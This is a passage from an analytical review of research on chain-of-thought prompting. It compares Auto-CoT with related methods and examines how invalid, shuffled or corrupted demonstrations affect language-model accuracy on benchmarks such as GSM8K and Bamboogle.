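| Test | Hand-written, answers only | Zero-shot CoT | Manual-CoT | Auto-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 33.8% | 78.7% | 91.7% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K | 15.6% | 40.7% | 46.9% | 47.9% |
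| AddSub | 83.3% | 74.7% | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| AQUA-RAT | 24.8% | 33.5% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| SingleEq | 82.7% | 78.7% | 86.6% | 87.0% |
| SVAMP | 65.7% | 63.7% | 68.9% | 69.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.5% | 64.6% | 73.5% | 74.4% |
| StrategyQA | 65.9% | 54.8% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Last Letter | 0.2% | 57.6% | 59.0% | 59.7% |
| Coin Flip | 57.2% | 91.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |

Auto-CoT beat Manual-CoT on nine tests and tied on the tenth, but most of the leads are tiny. The lead on MultiArith is 0.3 points, or two questions out of 600. Chance could easily move a score near 92% by a point in either direction. The leads on AddSub and Coin Flip are larger, at 3.5 and 2.7 points. On the two commonsense tests, demonstrations without any rationale scored highest, so the quality of the rationales can't have mattered much there.

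Auto-CoT's small, consistent wins are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Zhang and colleagues ran only the Auto-CoT column themselves and copied the rest from the papers by Kojima and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues. Any difference in how the groups ran the model or extracted its answers would affect all ten comparisons at once. The prompts also differ in that only the Auto-CoT prompt ends with "Let's think step by step" in Amazon's published *auto-cot* code.

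Auto-CoT's demonstration questions also matched the tests better. For each of the six arithmetic tests, it built a new set of demonstrations from that test's own questions, while Manual-CoT reused one set for five of them. Amazon's code, run as instructed, builds the MultiArith demonstrations from a saved log of zero-shot CoT on MultiArith, then runs the test on that same dataset. This gives away no correct answers, but it tailors the prompt to the test, and someone with a single question has no such collection of questions to build demonstrations from.

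The abstract of the paper's 2023 conference version described Auto-CoT's performance as "on par with Manual-CoT", which is a fair summary for this model. An earlier version said that Auto-CoT consistently matched or exceeded Manual-CoT.

The results on other models are mixed. Zhang and colleagues repeated three tests with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. Auto-CoT scored higher than hand-written demonstrations on GSM8K (62.8% against 59.4%) and AddSub (91.9% against 84.6%), but lower on MultiArith (93.2% against 96.8%). Jin and Lu (2024), in *Self-Harmonized Chain of Thought*, ran both methods on GPT-3.5-Turbo with all ten tests. Auto-CoT averaged 79.2% against 80.9% for hand-written demonstrations and scored lower on seven tests, with the largest deficit on StrategyQA (56.4% against 63.2%).

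On GSM8K, an average of 1.7 of the eight demonstrations in Auto-CoT's prompts were wrong, yet text-davinci-002 did no worse with them than with carefully hand-written examples. A prompt can evidently contain a few wrong answers and still work well. This result doesn't show how much the errors hurt accuracy, because better-matched questions may have made up for the loss.

### Questions that arrive in batches

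Zhang and colleagues also made a version for cases where the full set of questions isn't available in advance. The MultiArith questions arrive in 20 batches of 30. The model answers the first batch by zero-shot CoT, and the program stores each question with its rationale. For each later batch, the program builds demonstrations from the stored material, then adds the new questions and rationales to the store.

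On the first batch, the method is the same as zero-shot CoT, so accuracy is the same. From the second batch on, accuracy was comparable with Manual-CoT. This answers part of the objection about test questions, since the demonstrations come only from questions the model has already processed. But with 30 questions in a batch, one question changes the score by 3.3 points, so the batch-by-batch results show only that the method is roughly as good as Manual-CoT. Zhang's slides replace "comparably" with the stronger "even better than Manual-CoT".

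The store also keeps wrong rationales, and later rationales build on them. This did no visible harm on MultiArith, but it might on a task where the model fails more often to begin with.

### Agreement among sampled answers

Later methods use signs of a rationale's correctness that don't require a label, such as agreement between repeated answers. A language model can answer the same question several times with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and answers that recur are more often right than answers that vary.

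*Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Self-Adaptive Prompting* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called COSP. The model answers each unlabelled question several times by zero-shot CoT. COSP then measures how much the answers vary by computing their entropy, *H* = −Σ *p*(*a*) ln *p*(*a*), where *p*(*a*) is the share of samples that give answer *a*. If ten samples all give 15, the entropy is 0. If nine give 15 and one gives 16, it is about 0.33, and if they split evenly between the two, it is about 0.69. COSP ranks rationales from low-entropy questions higher, penalises repetitive ones and is designed to keep the chosen set varied. The selected rationales are used as demonstrations in the prompt.

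The repetition penalty would count against a rationale like Wendy's, which restates its question twice. Auto-CoT's filters contain nothing of the kind.

COSP works only with answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or option letters. *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting* (USP), by Wan, Sun and colleagues (2023), extends the approach to other tasks. For classification, USP uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the labels. For short answers, it uses agreement between samples, as COSP does. For longer texts such as summaries, it measures how much the wording of different samples overlaps.

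All these measures track the model's confidence, and a model can be confidently wrong. If it misreads "the rest" in the same way every time, its answers agree perfectly and the entropy is zero. Selecting by agreement therefore removes mistakes that vary from one answer to the next but keeps systematic ones, the kind that filled Auto-CoT's frequent-error cluster.

### Demonstrations that rewrite one another

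Jin and Lu saw a different weakness in Auto-CoT. Because its questions are varied, its rationales may each lay out the solution differently. Their method, ECHO, starts with clustering and zero-shot CoT, as Auto-CoT does. It then removes one demonstration at random and shows the model all the others. The model writes a new rationale for the removed question, which replaces the old one. A round ends when ECHO has done this for every demonstration.

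The rationales grow more alike over successive rounds. In one example, a rationale about coins initially starts by finding how many nickels Sam had, and one about snacks starts by adding the weights. After three rounds, these and a third about pencils all open with "First, we need to add", give the sum with a bracketed note on what each number stands for, and end with a sentence that begins with "So".

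Jin and Lu argue that this should make the rationales better as well as more uniform. Let *R* be the rationales from zero-shot CoT and *R*₀ the ones that the model writes with *R* as its demonstrations. Auto-CoT's success suggests that *R*₀ is at least as likely to be correct as *R*. If each later round brings a similar improvement, the rationales will keep getting better. But the evidence from Auto-CoT covers only the first step, from no demonstrations to some. Later rounds replace one set of demonstrations with another, which is not guaranteed to help. In Jin and Lu's results, going from one round to four (with the largest number of clusters) raised accuracy on five tests and lowered it on five, although the average rose from 80.8% to 82.0%.

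Their headline gain of 2.8 points over Auto-CoT comes from that last setting, the best of the three. The setting they chose for their main experiment gained 1.7 points and reached 80.9%, the same as hand-written demonstrations.

ECHO's gain fits the idea that a consistent style helps, as does Pushkin and colleagues' finding that Mathstral did better with solutions in its own style. But rewriting a demonstration can also fix a wrong step, so the gain may come from correctness instead, and accuracy on the ten tests doesn't show which explanation is right. Jin and Lu favour style, citing a theory that people learn best when the material makes few demands on working memory. Whether that theory applies to a language model reading a prompt is unknown.

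### Problems the model makes up

Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, removed the need for a collection of questions. They give the model a problem and instruct it to recall a few relevant problems that differ from one another, solve each, and then solve the original. The model writes the questions, rationales and answers of its demonstrations in a single output.

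Having the model invent related problems as demonstrations suits a person with only one question, and the demonstrations fit that question closely. But this closeness brings back the danger that led Auto-CoT to use clusters. A model that misunderstands a problem may well invent related problems and misunderstand them in the same way. It may also invent a problem that has no solution. Telling the model to make the problems different from one another offers some protection, but it may still misunderstand all of them as it did the original.

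### What labelled answers make possible

With labelled answers, a method can discard rationales that reach a wrong answer. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this in *STaR*. Their model writes rationales for training questions, and they keep those that reach the labelled answer. When the model gets a question wrong, it tries again with the correct answer as a hint. The researchers then finetune the model on the rationales they kept and repeat the process. Auto-CoT has no labelled answers, so it can't check rationales against them or use them as hints.

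*Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data* (Shum, Diao and Zhang, 2023) applied the same test to demonstrations in a prompt. Its method, Automate-CoT, has the model write rationales for labelled questions, prunes those with wrong answers, and selects demonstrations from the rest. The pruning assumes that a right answer requires right reasoning. It would have removed the rationales with Sloane's 500 customers and Laurel's 63 outfits from Auto-CoT's GSM8K prompt, but kept the one with the false age because its final answer is correct.

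Shum and colleagues found that selecting questions by k-means clustering generally beat hand-written demonstrations but trailed Automate-CoT by 2.6 points. They attributed the gap to difficulty, since most of the questions that clustering chose on GSM8K needed three or four steps and harder ones were missing. A method without labels could choose harder questions, but Auto-CoT keeps out most mistakes by preferring short questions and rationales. Longer problems would lead to more wrong demonstrations, which it could not remove without labels.

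## Demonstrations rewritten by hand with invalid steps

Wang and colleagues rewrote the rationales in existing demonstrations by hand so that the steps no longer led from the question to the answer. They kept the questions fixed, whereas Auto-CoT changes both the questions and the rationales. With the rewritten demonstrations, text-davinci-002 solved 39.5% of GSM8K problems, compared with 48.5% with valid rationales and 15.4% with answers alone.

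The study first appeared in December 2022 and was revised in 2023. Sewon Min, a co-author, had led the work on random labels, and the group wanted to know whether invalid reasoning in demonstrations would hurt performance as little as random labels had. They thought it might hurt more, because demonstrations that teach a model to reason badly could plausibly do more harm than demonstrations with no reasoning.

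### Numbers and the words around them

Wang and colleagues divide a rationale into bridging objects and language templates. Bridging objects are the items a model has to pass through to reach the answer. In arithmetic they are numbers and equations, and in factual questions they are the people, places and things involved. Language templates are the surrounding words, which relate the objects to one another and to the question. In "in total they had 32 + 42 = 74", the equation is the bridging object and the rest is the template.

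In one of the arithmetic demonstrations, Leah had 32 chocolates and her sister had 42. They ate 35, and the question is how many are left. The table shows the valid and invalid rationales in shortened form.

| Part | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from the question | Leah had 32 and her sister had 42 | The same |
| First inference | Together they had 32 + 42 = 74 | The sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah |
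| Second inference | After eating 35, they had 74 − 35 = 39 left | After eating 35, since 10 + 35 = 45, they had 45 − 6 = 39 left |
| Final answer | 39 | 39 |

The sister did have 10 more chocolates than Leah, but that doesn't help answer the question. Adding the 35 they ate to this difference makes no sense, and the 6 has no basis, but the final answer is still right.

The researchers rewrote all eight arithmetic demonstrations in this way. They kept the restated facts and changed both the numbers and the words in everything after them. They made the changes drastic so that hardly any usable reasoning remained, rather than inserting a slip into a good solution. In another demonstration, Jason has 20 lollipops, gives some to Denny and has 12 left. The invalid rationale adds 20 and 12 to get 32, then divides by 4 to reach the correct answer, 8, based on the groundless claim that Jason has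 four times as many as Denny.

Every calculation in the eight rationales is arithmetically correct, and all but one of the final answers are right. The exception is a problem in which Michael has 58 golf balls and loses 23 and then 2. This leaves 33, but the invalid rationale gives 37 as the final answer.

The arithmetic prompt is almost a pure test of invalid steps, but the factual prompt also has wrong answers in two of its four demonstrations. One of these asks why the founder of the fashion line Versus died. Its rationale goes from the year 2009 to the death of Michael Jackson and gives the answer "Intoxication", although Gianni Versace was shot. Another demonstration reaches the right answer through invalid steps. The question is who the grandchild of Dambar Shah was, and the rationale moves from Dambar Shah to the kingdom he ruled, then to the prince who founded it, and then to that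 prince's child, Rudra Shah, who happens to be the right answer.

### How much of the benefit remains

To limit costs, Wang and colleagues used a random sample of 800 of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions. For factual reasoning, they used all 125 questions in Bamboogle, each of which requires combining several facts. They chose these two tests because CoT prompting was known to help a lot on both. They scored Bamboogle answers by F1, which gives partial credit for answers that partly match the correct one.

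According to the paper's abstract, invalid demonstrations achieve "over 80-90%" of the performance of valid ones. For final answers, this is the score with invalid demonstrations divided by the score with valid ones, which is 39.5/48.5, or 81%, on GSM8K and 39.4/45.2, or 87%, on Bamboogle.

These ratios give the rationales credit for questions that the model could answer without them. Demonstrations with bare answers scored 15.4% on GSM8K and 20.6 on Bamboogle, so by the same method they would "achieve" 32% and 46% of CoT performance despite containing no reasoning. A better measure of what the rationales contribute is the share of the gain that remains:

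(invalid − bare answers) / (valid − bare answers)

On GSM8K, demonstrations with invalid steps kept (39.5 − 15.4)/(48.5 − 15.4) = 24.1/33.1, or about 73%, of the benefit of valid ones. On Bamboogle, they kept 18.8/24.6, or about 76%. Losing only about a quarter of the benefit is striking, given how little sense the demonstrations made.

The "90%" in the abstract comes from a different score, which measures whether the model's rationales contain the intermediate numbers or names that a correct solution passes through. Wang and colleagues consider this measure fairer, since a rationale that goes wrong only at its last step still gets most of the credit. Recall, the share of required items that appeared, fell from 43.9 to 39.8 on GSM8K (91% retained) and from 45.2 to 44.4 on Bamboogle (98% retained). These figures can't be converted into a share of the gain, because bare-answer prompts produce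 no rationale to score.

Some other accounts seem to understate the effect of invalid demonstrations, which lose about a quarter of the gain. Wang and colleagues wrote in the abstract of a workshop version that prompting with invalid demonstrations "affects little" in CoT reasoning. *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023) likewise reports that earlier work found "little effect".

### Testing the loss question by question

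Nine points on 800 questions is a difference of 72 questions. Whether that could be chance depends on how the model did with each prompt on the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of paired comparison for comparing two models. Wang and colleagues report that the two prompts led to different results on 196 questions. The model got 134 of these right only with valid demonstrations and 62 only with invalid ones.

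If the prompts were equally good, each of the 196 questions would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The difference between heads and tails in 196 tosses has a standard deviation of √196 = 14. The actual difference is far outside that range:

(134 − 62)/√196 = 72/14 ≈ 5.1

A gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in a million. The same counts give a 95% confidence interval for the loss of roughly 5.6 to 12.4 percentage points, which is modest compared with the 33 points that valid rationales add.

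Wang and colleagues instead take the 62 questions as further evidence that the validity of the demonstrations has no strong connection to the quality of the model's output, and conclude that there is "a low chance for any systematic difference" between the two prompts. But almost any change to a prompt makes a model gain some questions and lose others. If there were no systematic difference, the gains and losses should nearly cancel out, as they did when Cheng and colleagues added demonstrations to the prompt for Llama-3.1-8B. A split of 134 to 62 is too uneven to support Wang and colleagues' conclusion.

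The evidence from Bamboogle is much weaker. The prompts differed on 20 questions, 14 favouring valid demonstrations and 6 invalid ones. The same calculation gives 8/√20 ≈ 1.8, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in nine.

The claim about systematic differences is easier to defend if it refers to the kind of reasoning the model does. The researchers classified the model's errors on 20 GSM8K questions that it got right only with valid demonstrations, and on 20 that it got right only with invalid ones. One group had four miscalculations, seven missing steps and nine misunderstandings, and the other had four, five and eleven. Samples this small would reveal only a large difference, but they show no sign that invalid demonstrations led to a new type of mistake. The drop in performance was also about the same for problems that need few steps and problems that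 need many.

### Sound rationales from unsound examples

After invalid demonstrations, the model wrote rationales much like those it wrote after valid ones. When its final answer was right, the steps leading to it were almost always sound. It did not add irrelevant quantities or introduce unexplained numbers, as the demonstrations had done.

The model can't have learned to write sound steps from demonstrations that contained hardly any. Wang and colleagues conclude that it acquired most of this ability in its original training, and that the demonstrations mainly bring it out by showing the model what its output should look like. The zero-shot results of Kojima and colleagues support this.

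The correct final answers in these demonstrations still give the model information about the task. They can't explain the result by themselves, since the bare-answer prompt also had correct answers and scored only 15.4%. But the experiment doesn't rule out that they help the model compensate for the invalid steps.

Wang and colleagues also see a drawback in the model's behaviour. If someone had intended the invalid demonstrations as instructions to produce invalid reasoning, the model would have failed the task. A model that falls back on what it already knows may likewise ignore unusual information in a prompt, even when the user needs the model to follow it. The researchers add that high scores on familiar tasks are poor evidence that models can learn to reason from examples, though their results don't show that models are incapable of it. They recommend testing on tasks where models have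 less prior knowledge.

### Changing the order and the subject

If valid steps account for only about a quarter of the benefit, other properties of the demonstrations must account for much of the rest. The invalid rationales still used the question's numbers and subject, and each step still seemed to build on the one before. To test these properties, Wang and colleagues went back to the valid demonstrations and changed either the order or the relevance of one component (the bridging objects or the language templates) or of both components together. The table shows the six resulting alterations, using shortened versions of Leah's rationale.

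| Alteration | Leah's rationale | GSM8K accuracy | Bamboogle F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (valid) | They had 32 + 42 = 74. After eating 35, 74 − 35 = 39 are left. Answer: 39. | 48.5% | 45.2 |
| Numbers out of order | Leah had 32 + 42 = 74, her sister 32. In total, 74 − 35 = 39. After eating 35, 42 are left. Answer: 39. | 35.8% | 37.4 |
| Words out of order | After eating 32, 42 are left. Leah had 32 + 42 = 74, her sister 35. In total, 74 − 35 = 39. Answer: 39. | 25.8% | 32.1 |
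| Both out of order | After eating 32 + 42 = 74, 32 are left. Leah had 74 − 35 = 39, her sister 35. In total, 42. Answer: 39. | 23.1% | 33.8 |
| Unrelated numbers | Leah had 19, her sister 31, so 19 + 31 = 50. After eating 29, 50 − 29 = 21 are left. Answer: 21. | 27.5% | 34.0 |
| Unrelated words | Patricia will donate 32 inches of hair and wants to keep 42, so she needs 32 + 42 = 74. She has 35 and must grow 74 − 35 = 39. Answer: 39. | 32.8% | 29.4 |
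| Both unrelated | As above, but with 19, 31 and 29. She needs 50 and must grow 21. Answer: 21. | 11.0% | 23.9 |

(In Bamboogle, names take the place of numbers.)

Each of these alterations lowered GSM8K accuracy more than invalid steps did. Scrambling both components left only 23% of the gain. Making both irrelevant brought accuracy below the 15.4% that the model achieved with answer-only demonstrations. Wang and colleagues conclude that relevance and coherence are key to CoT prompting and that validity plays a minor part.

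The model scored low with irrelevant demonstrations because it often wrote about something other than the question. The researchers read 20 of the rationales it wrote for GSM8K under this prompt, and 15 were off topic. Many returned to the same subjects, such as cats and dogs or passengers and buses, which the researchers suspect are common in the mathematical text in the model's training data. When the demonstrations had unrelated numbers, with or without unrelated words, the model also used under 60% of the numbers in the test question, compared with about 80% for the other prompts.

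Some of the alterations, however, change more than one thing. With unrelated numbers, Leah's demonstration ends in 21, the wrong answer to its question, so the loss may come partly from wrong answers. With the numbers out of order, the last step leaves 42 chocolates but the stated answer is 39, so the reasoning no longer matches the answer. The version with both components out of order has the same problem.

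The two versions that alter only the words are easier to interpret. With unrelated words, the answer still matches the question and the steps, and Patricia's rationale would correctly solve a problem about hair. Accuracy fell by 15.7 points, which suggests that being about the wrong subject is harmful in itself. With the words out of order, the equations are still true, follow the correct sequence and reach the right answer, yet accuracy fell by 22.7 points. The model did far better with nonsensical reasoning in readable sentences than with these correct calculations in mismatched sentences.

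Scrambling a rationale also makes it invalid, and invalidity alone lowered the score by 9 points. If the two losses add up, the disrupted word order accounts for the remaining 14 points or so, which is still the larger part. The actual split could be different, because the invalid rationales and the scrambled ones are invalid in different ways.

The ranking of the alterations also depends on the test. On GSM8K, putting words out of order lowered scores more than using unrelated words, but on Bamboogle unrelated words lowered them more. Bamboogle has too few questions to settle such comparisons, and its scores were even slightly higher when both components were scrambled than when only the words were.

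Format matters more than correctness in these results only if "format" includes order and relevance, as well as the appearance of step-by-step reasoning. All seven of the altered and invalid prompts have that appearance, but their GSM8K scores range from 11.0% to 39.5%.

The model did not copy the bad logic of the invalid demonstrations, though it did copy other flaws. It wrote off-topic rationales after off-topic demonstrations, and when the researchers read 20 rationales written after demonstrations with words out of order, 14 were scrambled too. This may be because the eight invalid rationales each contain a different error, which leaves no pattern to continue, while the off-topic ones all depart from their questions. In Auto-CoT's experiments, when demonstrations repeated the same misreading, the model repeated it too. The finding about invalid demonstrations may therefore apply to varied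 errors but not to a mistake that recurs throughout the prompt.

### Results on other models

Invalid steps hurt OpenAI's text-davinci-003 less than its predecessor, text-davinci-002. The newer model kept about 92% of its gain from CoT, compared with 73% for text-davinci-002 and about 76% for PaLM. The original GPT-3 was unsuitable for this experiment because, without instruction tuning, it gained little even from valid rationales.

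Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on arithmetic and factual questions with written rationales. None of the alterations changed its GSM8K scores much, but they lowered its Bamboogle scores by 3 to 8 points. Wang and colleagues take the results for text-davinci-003 and Flan-PaLM as support for their view that a model with more prior knowledge of a task depends less on the demonstrations.

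That explanation is reasonable, but Flan-PaLM's results are not evidence that format matters more than correctness. If a model scores about the same on GSM8K when the demonstrations are about hair instead of chocolates, their relevance affects its score as little as their validity does. The demonstrations seem to contribute nothing except, perhaps, a signal to write out steps.

### Two tasks, one set of errors and retired models

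The experiment covers only two kinds of task. Wang and colleagues left out symbolic tasks such as Last Letter because the rationales for those tasks repeat one sentence pattern, which leaves no varied templates to scramble or replace. Critics objected that the tasks were too few and too easy. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on harder tasks.

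Each task also has only one set of invalid rationales. The researchers wrote them by hand because generating them automatically proved difficult, and they suggest that future work should use a classification of logical fallacies. The paired test shows that the loss on GSM8K would very likely recur with other questions of the same kind, but not that it would recur with other invalid demonstrations, since the experiment sampled 800 questions and only one set of bad reasoning. With invalid steps written by someone else, the loss might be 3 points or 20.

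Researchers can no longer repeat the main experiment exactly through OpenAI's service. OpenAI told developers to replace older models such as text-davinci-003 by 4 January 2024, and a shutdown email quoted by a user in the forum thread *Old models are already gone :(, it said January 4th!* also lists text-davinci-002. Newer models can't simply replace them on GSM8K. The experiment measures how much of the gain from demonstrations remains when the steps are wrong, but Cheng and colleagues found that recent strong models usually do no better with valid demonstrations than with an instruction to reason step by step.

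## Which errors in demonstrations do damage

Wang and colleagues tested one set of invalid steps, and other kinds of error have very different effects. Some do not measurably hurt the model's performance, while others make it perform worse than it does with no demonstrations. The study that introduced Auto-CoT includes examples of both, with the same model and test.

### Wrong answers and shuffled parts

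Zhang and colleagues varied how many of the demonstrations in a MultiArith prompt had wrong answers. With the varied questions that Auto-CoT picks, text-davinci-002 lost no significant accuracy even when half were wrong. When all the demonstrations came from the test question's own cluster, the wrong ones did more harm. This would be explained if the model copies mistakes from similar questions, but a cluster that supplies many wrong demonstrations probably also contains harder test questions, which may account for part of the decline.

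Another experiment started with the hand-written prompt, which scores 91.7%, and shuffled one part among the demonstrations. The table shows which links each shuffle leaves intact.

| Shuffled part | Rationale fits question | Answer fits rationale | Answer fits question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes | 91.7% |
| Questions | No | Yes | No | 73.8% |
| Rationales | No | No | Yes | 43.8% |
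| Answers | Yes | No | No | 17.0% |

All three shuffled prompts scored below the 78.7% that the trigger phrase reaches without demonstrations. This seems to conflict with the finding that half the demonstrations can be wrong.

A typical wrong demonstration shows how the two results fit together. In one, 15 people eat at a restaurant where adult meals cost $5 and the 8 children eat free. The model correctly calculates that 7 adults pay $35, then adds the 8 children to get $43. The last step makes no sense, but the rationale is about its own question and leads to the stated answer. With this demonstration in the prompt, the model correctly solved a problem about cooking potatoes. Shuffling breaks the two links that the restaurant example preserves, the rationale's relevance to the question and its consistency with the answer.

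The prompt with shuffled answers produced the lowest score, even though its rationales are all still valid and relevant and only the final line of each demonstration is wrong. Because the scoring counts only final answers, the model may have solved many of the problems and then stated some other number, as the demonstrations did. Shuffled rationales probably did less harm because the answers still fitted the questions. A model can then ignore the rationale and answer directly, which scores 33.8% when demonstrations contain only answers. When the answers are shuffled, neither the question nor the rationale in a demonstration predicts its answer.

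The number of damaged demonstrations also differs. Shuffling affects every demonstration in the prompt, while the reassuring result comes from prompts in which at least half the demonstrations were correct.

With shuffled questions, the demonstrations kept 69% of the benefit of correct rationales on MultiArith. That is surprisingly high, because a similar change brought GSM8K accuracy below the level reached with bare answers. In that test, Wang and colleagues made both the numbers and the words irrelevant by giving each question a rationale and answer from another problem. The gap might arise because MultiArith is easier, or because the shuffled prompt still contains the question that each rationale belongs to.

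### Invalid steps on harder tasks

Schaeffer and colleagues used BIG-Bench Hard to address the objection that the earlier tasks were too few and too easy. The benchmark has 23 language and logic tasks on which no earlier model had beaten the average human rater. For each task, they wrote three demonstrations with invalid reasoning steps but correct answers, and compared them with three valid demonstrations and with demonstrations that gave only the answer. They tested only Codex, on roughly 200 to 250 questions per task.

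On average, the valid rationales did best, the invalid ones did nearly as well, and answers without rationales did worst. Results varied widely between tasks, and no kind of prompt did best on all of them.

However, the invalid demonstrations used by Schaeffer and colleagues are less flawed than those of Wang and colleagues. In one, the task is to evaluate "not ((not not True))". The rationale removes two of the "nots" on the grounds that English forbids multiple negatives, and reaches the right answer, False. But it begins with a correct statement of the rules for brackets and logical operators, and ends with the correct step that "not True" is False. Another demonstration has the wrong date for today, 12 November 2018, when tomorrow is 12 November 2019, but the right date for a year ago, 11 November 2018. A model could still learn much about the tasks from these examples. Schaeffer and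 colleagues therefore overstate how illogical their examples were when they conclude that "completely illogical reasoning" does not significantly harm performance.

The average also includes tasks that are weak tests of whether errors in demonstrations do damage. Most of Codex's improvement from CoT came on algorithmic tasks, and on some of the language tasks CoT helped little or lowered accuracy.

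While preparing their prompts, the researchers found unintended errors in the standard prompts, which Suzgun and others had published in 2022. In one, −41 × −3 turns into −61 × −3 without explanation, and the rationale still gives 123, the product of the original numbers. In another, a walker who should be back at the starting point is seven steps away. Suzgun and colleagues confirmed the errors. The discovery shows that such mistakes easily escape notice, but nobody measured how much damage they had done.

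### Numbers, equations and words

In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) divided rationales into three components. Symbols are the items the model reasons about, such as numbers, dates or athletes. Patterns are equations, or the fixed structure that connects the symbols. Text is everything else. The researchers changed one component at a time and tested PaLM-62B, a smaller version of PaLM, on four tasks: solving GSM8K problems, judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, working out dates, and sorting digits.

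| Demonstrations | GSM8K | Sports | Dates | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 10.1% | 71.1% | 31.6% | 46.0% |
| Correct rationales | 27.4% | 93.7% | 45.2% | 60.6% |
| Placeholders instead of symbols | 25.7% | 92.1% | 37.4% | 61.8% |
| Unusual symbols | 28.2% | 79.7% | 44.5% | 80.0% |
| Wrong patterns | 24.4% | 46.0% | 44.8% | 64.8% |
| No patterns | 21.5% | 79.0% | 34.2% | 45.0% |
| Patterns only | 10.0% | 74.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |
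| Names and objects that don't match the question | 16.6% | 69.2% | – | – |
| Unusual word order | 23.2% | 68.3% | 30.8% | – |

On GSM8K, the placeholders were Greek letters. For example, Shawn starts with α toys, gets β from each parent, and ends up with π. This demonstration has no arithmetic to get right or wrong, but it kept 90% of the benefit of ordinary rationales. Wrong patterns, with equations such as 5 + 3 = 7, kept 83%. False date calculations had almost no effect. One of the prompts with unusual dates contains an apparently accidental mistake, giving the day after 30 April 3069 as 31 April. It scored within a point of the correct prompt.

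In Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's sports task, a sentence is plausible if the athlete's sport matches the activity. A correct rationale might note that Jamal Murray plays basketball and that being perfect from the line is part of basketball. When the researchers replaced one of the sports with a wrong one, accuracy fell to 46.0%, which is 25 points lower than with demonstrations that gave only answers and slightly below guessing. This result contradicts their conclusion that factual patterns are "practically immaterial to the success of CoT".

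The model may have been actively producing wrong answers, possibly because the rationales in the demonstrations contradicted their answers. If the answers stayed the same, as the one-change-at-a-time design implies, a rationale might name two different sports, which points to "implausible", and the demonstration would still call the sentence plausible. A model that applied this reversed rule to correct facts would get most questions wrong. A false sum in a GSM8K demonstration doesn't reverse the rule for reaching the answer, which is still clear.

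Demonstrations also help less when the rationale doesn't match the question. The sports task tests this directly, because two of its prompts contain the same made-up rationale, in which Adair Foster is a basketball player and juggling paper cups is part of basketball. Accuracy was 79.7% when the demonstration's question was also about Foster, but 69.2% when it was about Murray. On GSM8K, pairing questions about Shawn's toys with rationales about Teddy's cookies removed more than 60% of the benefit, although the numbers and equations were correct. The model often copied the mismatch, so it might reason about sweaters when a question mentioned apples.

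Unusual word order could do more harm than false statements. The researchers rewrote correct rationales in the style of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, as in "With 5 toys, Shawn started." This lowered accuracy by 4 points on GSM8K. On the dates task, accuracy fell slightly below that of prompts with only answers, whereas wrong dates had lowered it by less than half a point. The tasks may differ because GSM8K rationales have separate equations, which the rewriting left unchanged, while date and sports rationales express their reasoning in sentences.

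### False sums that reach the answer

Not every study found the same small loss from false equations. Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, replaced intermediate values with wrong ones and carried the error through into the answer. In their version of the problem about Leah's chocolates, 32 + 42 makes 62, taking away 35 leaves 27, and the stated answer is 27 instead of 39. In other versions, they blanked out intermediate values, borrowed rationales from other demonstrations, or removed the words and left only the bare steps. The table gives the results for text-davinci-002.

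| Demonstrations | Last letters | Coin flips | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 16.0% | 99.0% | 26.5% |
| Correct rationales | 100% | 100% | 57.5% |
| Earlier values blank | 100% | 100% | 29.5% |
| Later values blank | 100% | 100% | 27.5% |
| Wrong values and answers | 99.5% | 100% | 16.5% |
| Rationales from other demonstrations | 13.0% | 69.0% | 34.5% |
| Steps without words | 100% | 100% | 45.5% |

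The GSM8K score with wrong values is 41 points below the score with correct ones and 10 below the score with bare answers. Wang and colleagues' invalid steps lowered the same model's score on the same test by 9 points, and the two results are closely comparable because both studies adapted rationales written by Wei and colleagues. However, Wang and colleagues kept every calculation true and nearly every final answer right, while Ye and colleagues changed both. Ye and colleagues' experiment can't separate the effect of the false sums from that of the wrong answers. PaLM-62B was little affected by equations like 5 + 3 = 7, which suggests that the wrong answers did more harm, but only tentatively, because the comparison involves different models.

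The size of the loss also depended on the model. The original GPT-3 kept about half of its GSM8K gain with the wrong values, while text-davinci-001, an intermediate version, lost all of it. All the scores are multiples of half a point, so each test probably had about 200 questions. Differences of 3 or 4 points could therefore be due to chance, but a difference of 41 could not.

On the last-letters task, the same kind of error did not hurt text-davinci-002. It still answered 99.5% of the questions correctly after seeing demonstrations that claimed "Bill" ends in y and "Gates" in e, then joined the letters into "ye". It did need a rationale, because its accuracy was only 16.0% without one, but it evidently took the procedure from the demonstrations and ignored their false letters. Finding a word's last letter is much easier than choosing and carrying out the calculations in a GSM8K problem,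 so a strong model has less need for correct examples. The errors did hurt the weaker text-davinci-001, whose accuracy fell from 85.0% to 67.5%.

The coin-flip task is a weak test of text-davinci-002, because the model scored 99.0% without any rationale. But rationales borrowed from other demonstrations lowered its score to 69.0%, so an unsuitable rationale can hurt performance even on a task the model can do without one.

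On GSM8K, rationales with missing values, such as a blank in place of 74, gave almost none of the benefit of complete ones, even though their final answers were right. The model did far better with only the equations, such as 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. PaLM-62B gained nothing from equations alone, but its demonstrations put the whole solution into one expression, such as 5 + (2 × 2) = 9. Writing out each intermediate result may matter more than the words around it, though the two models also differ.

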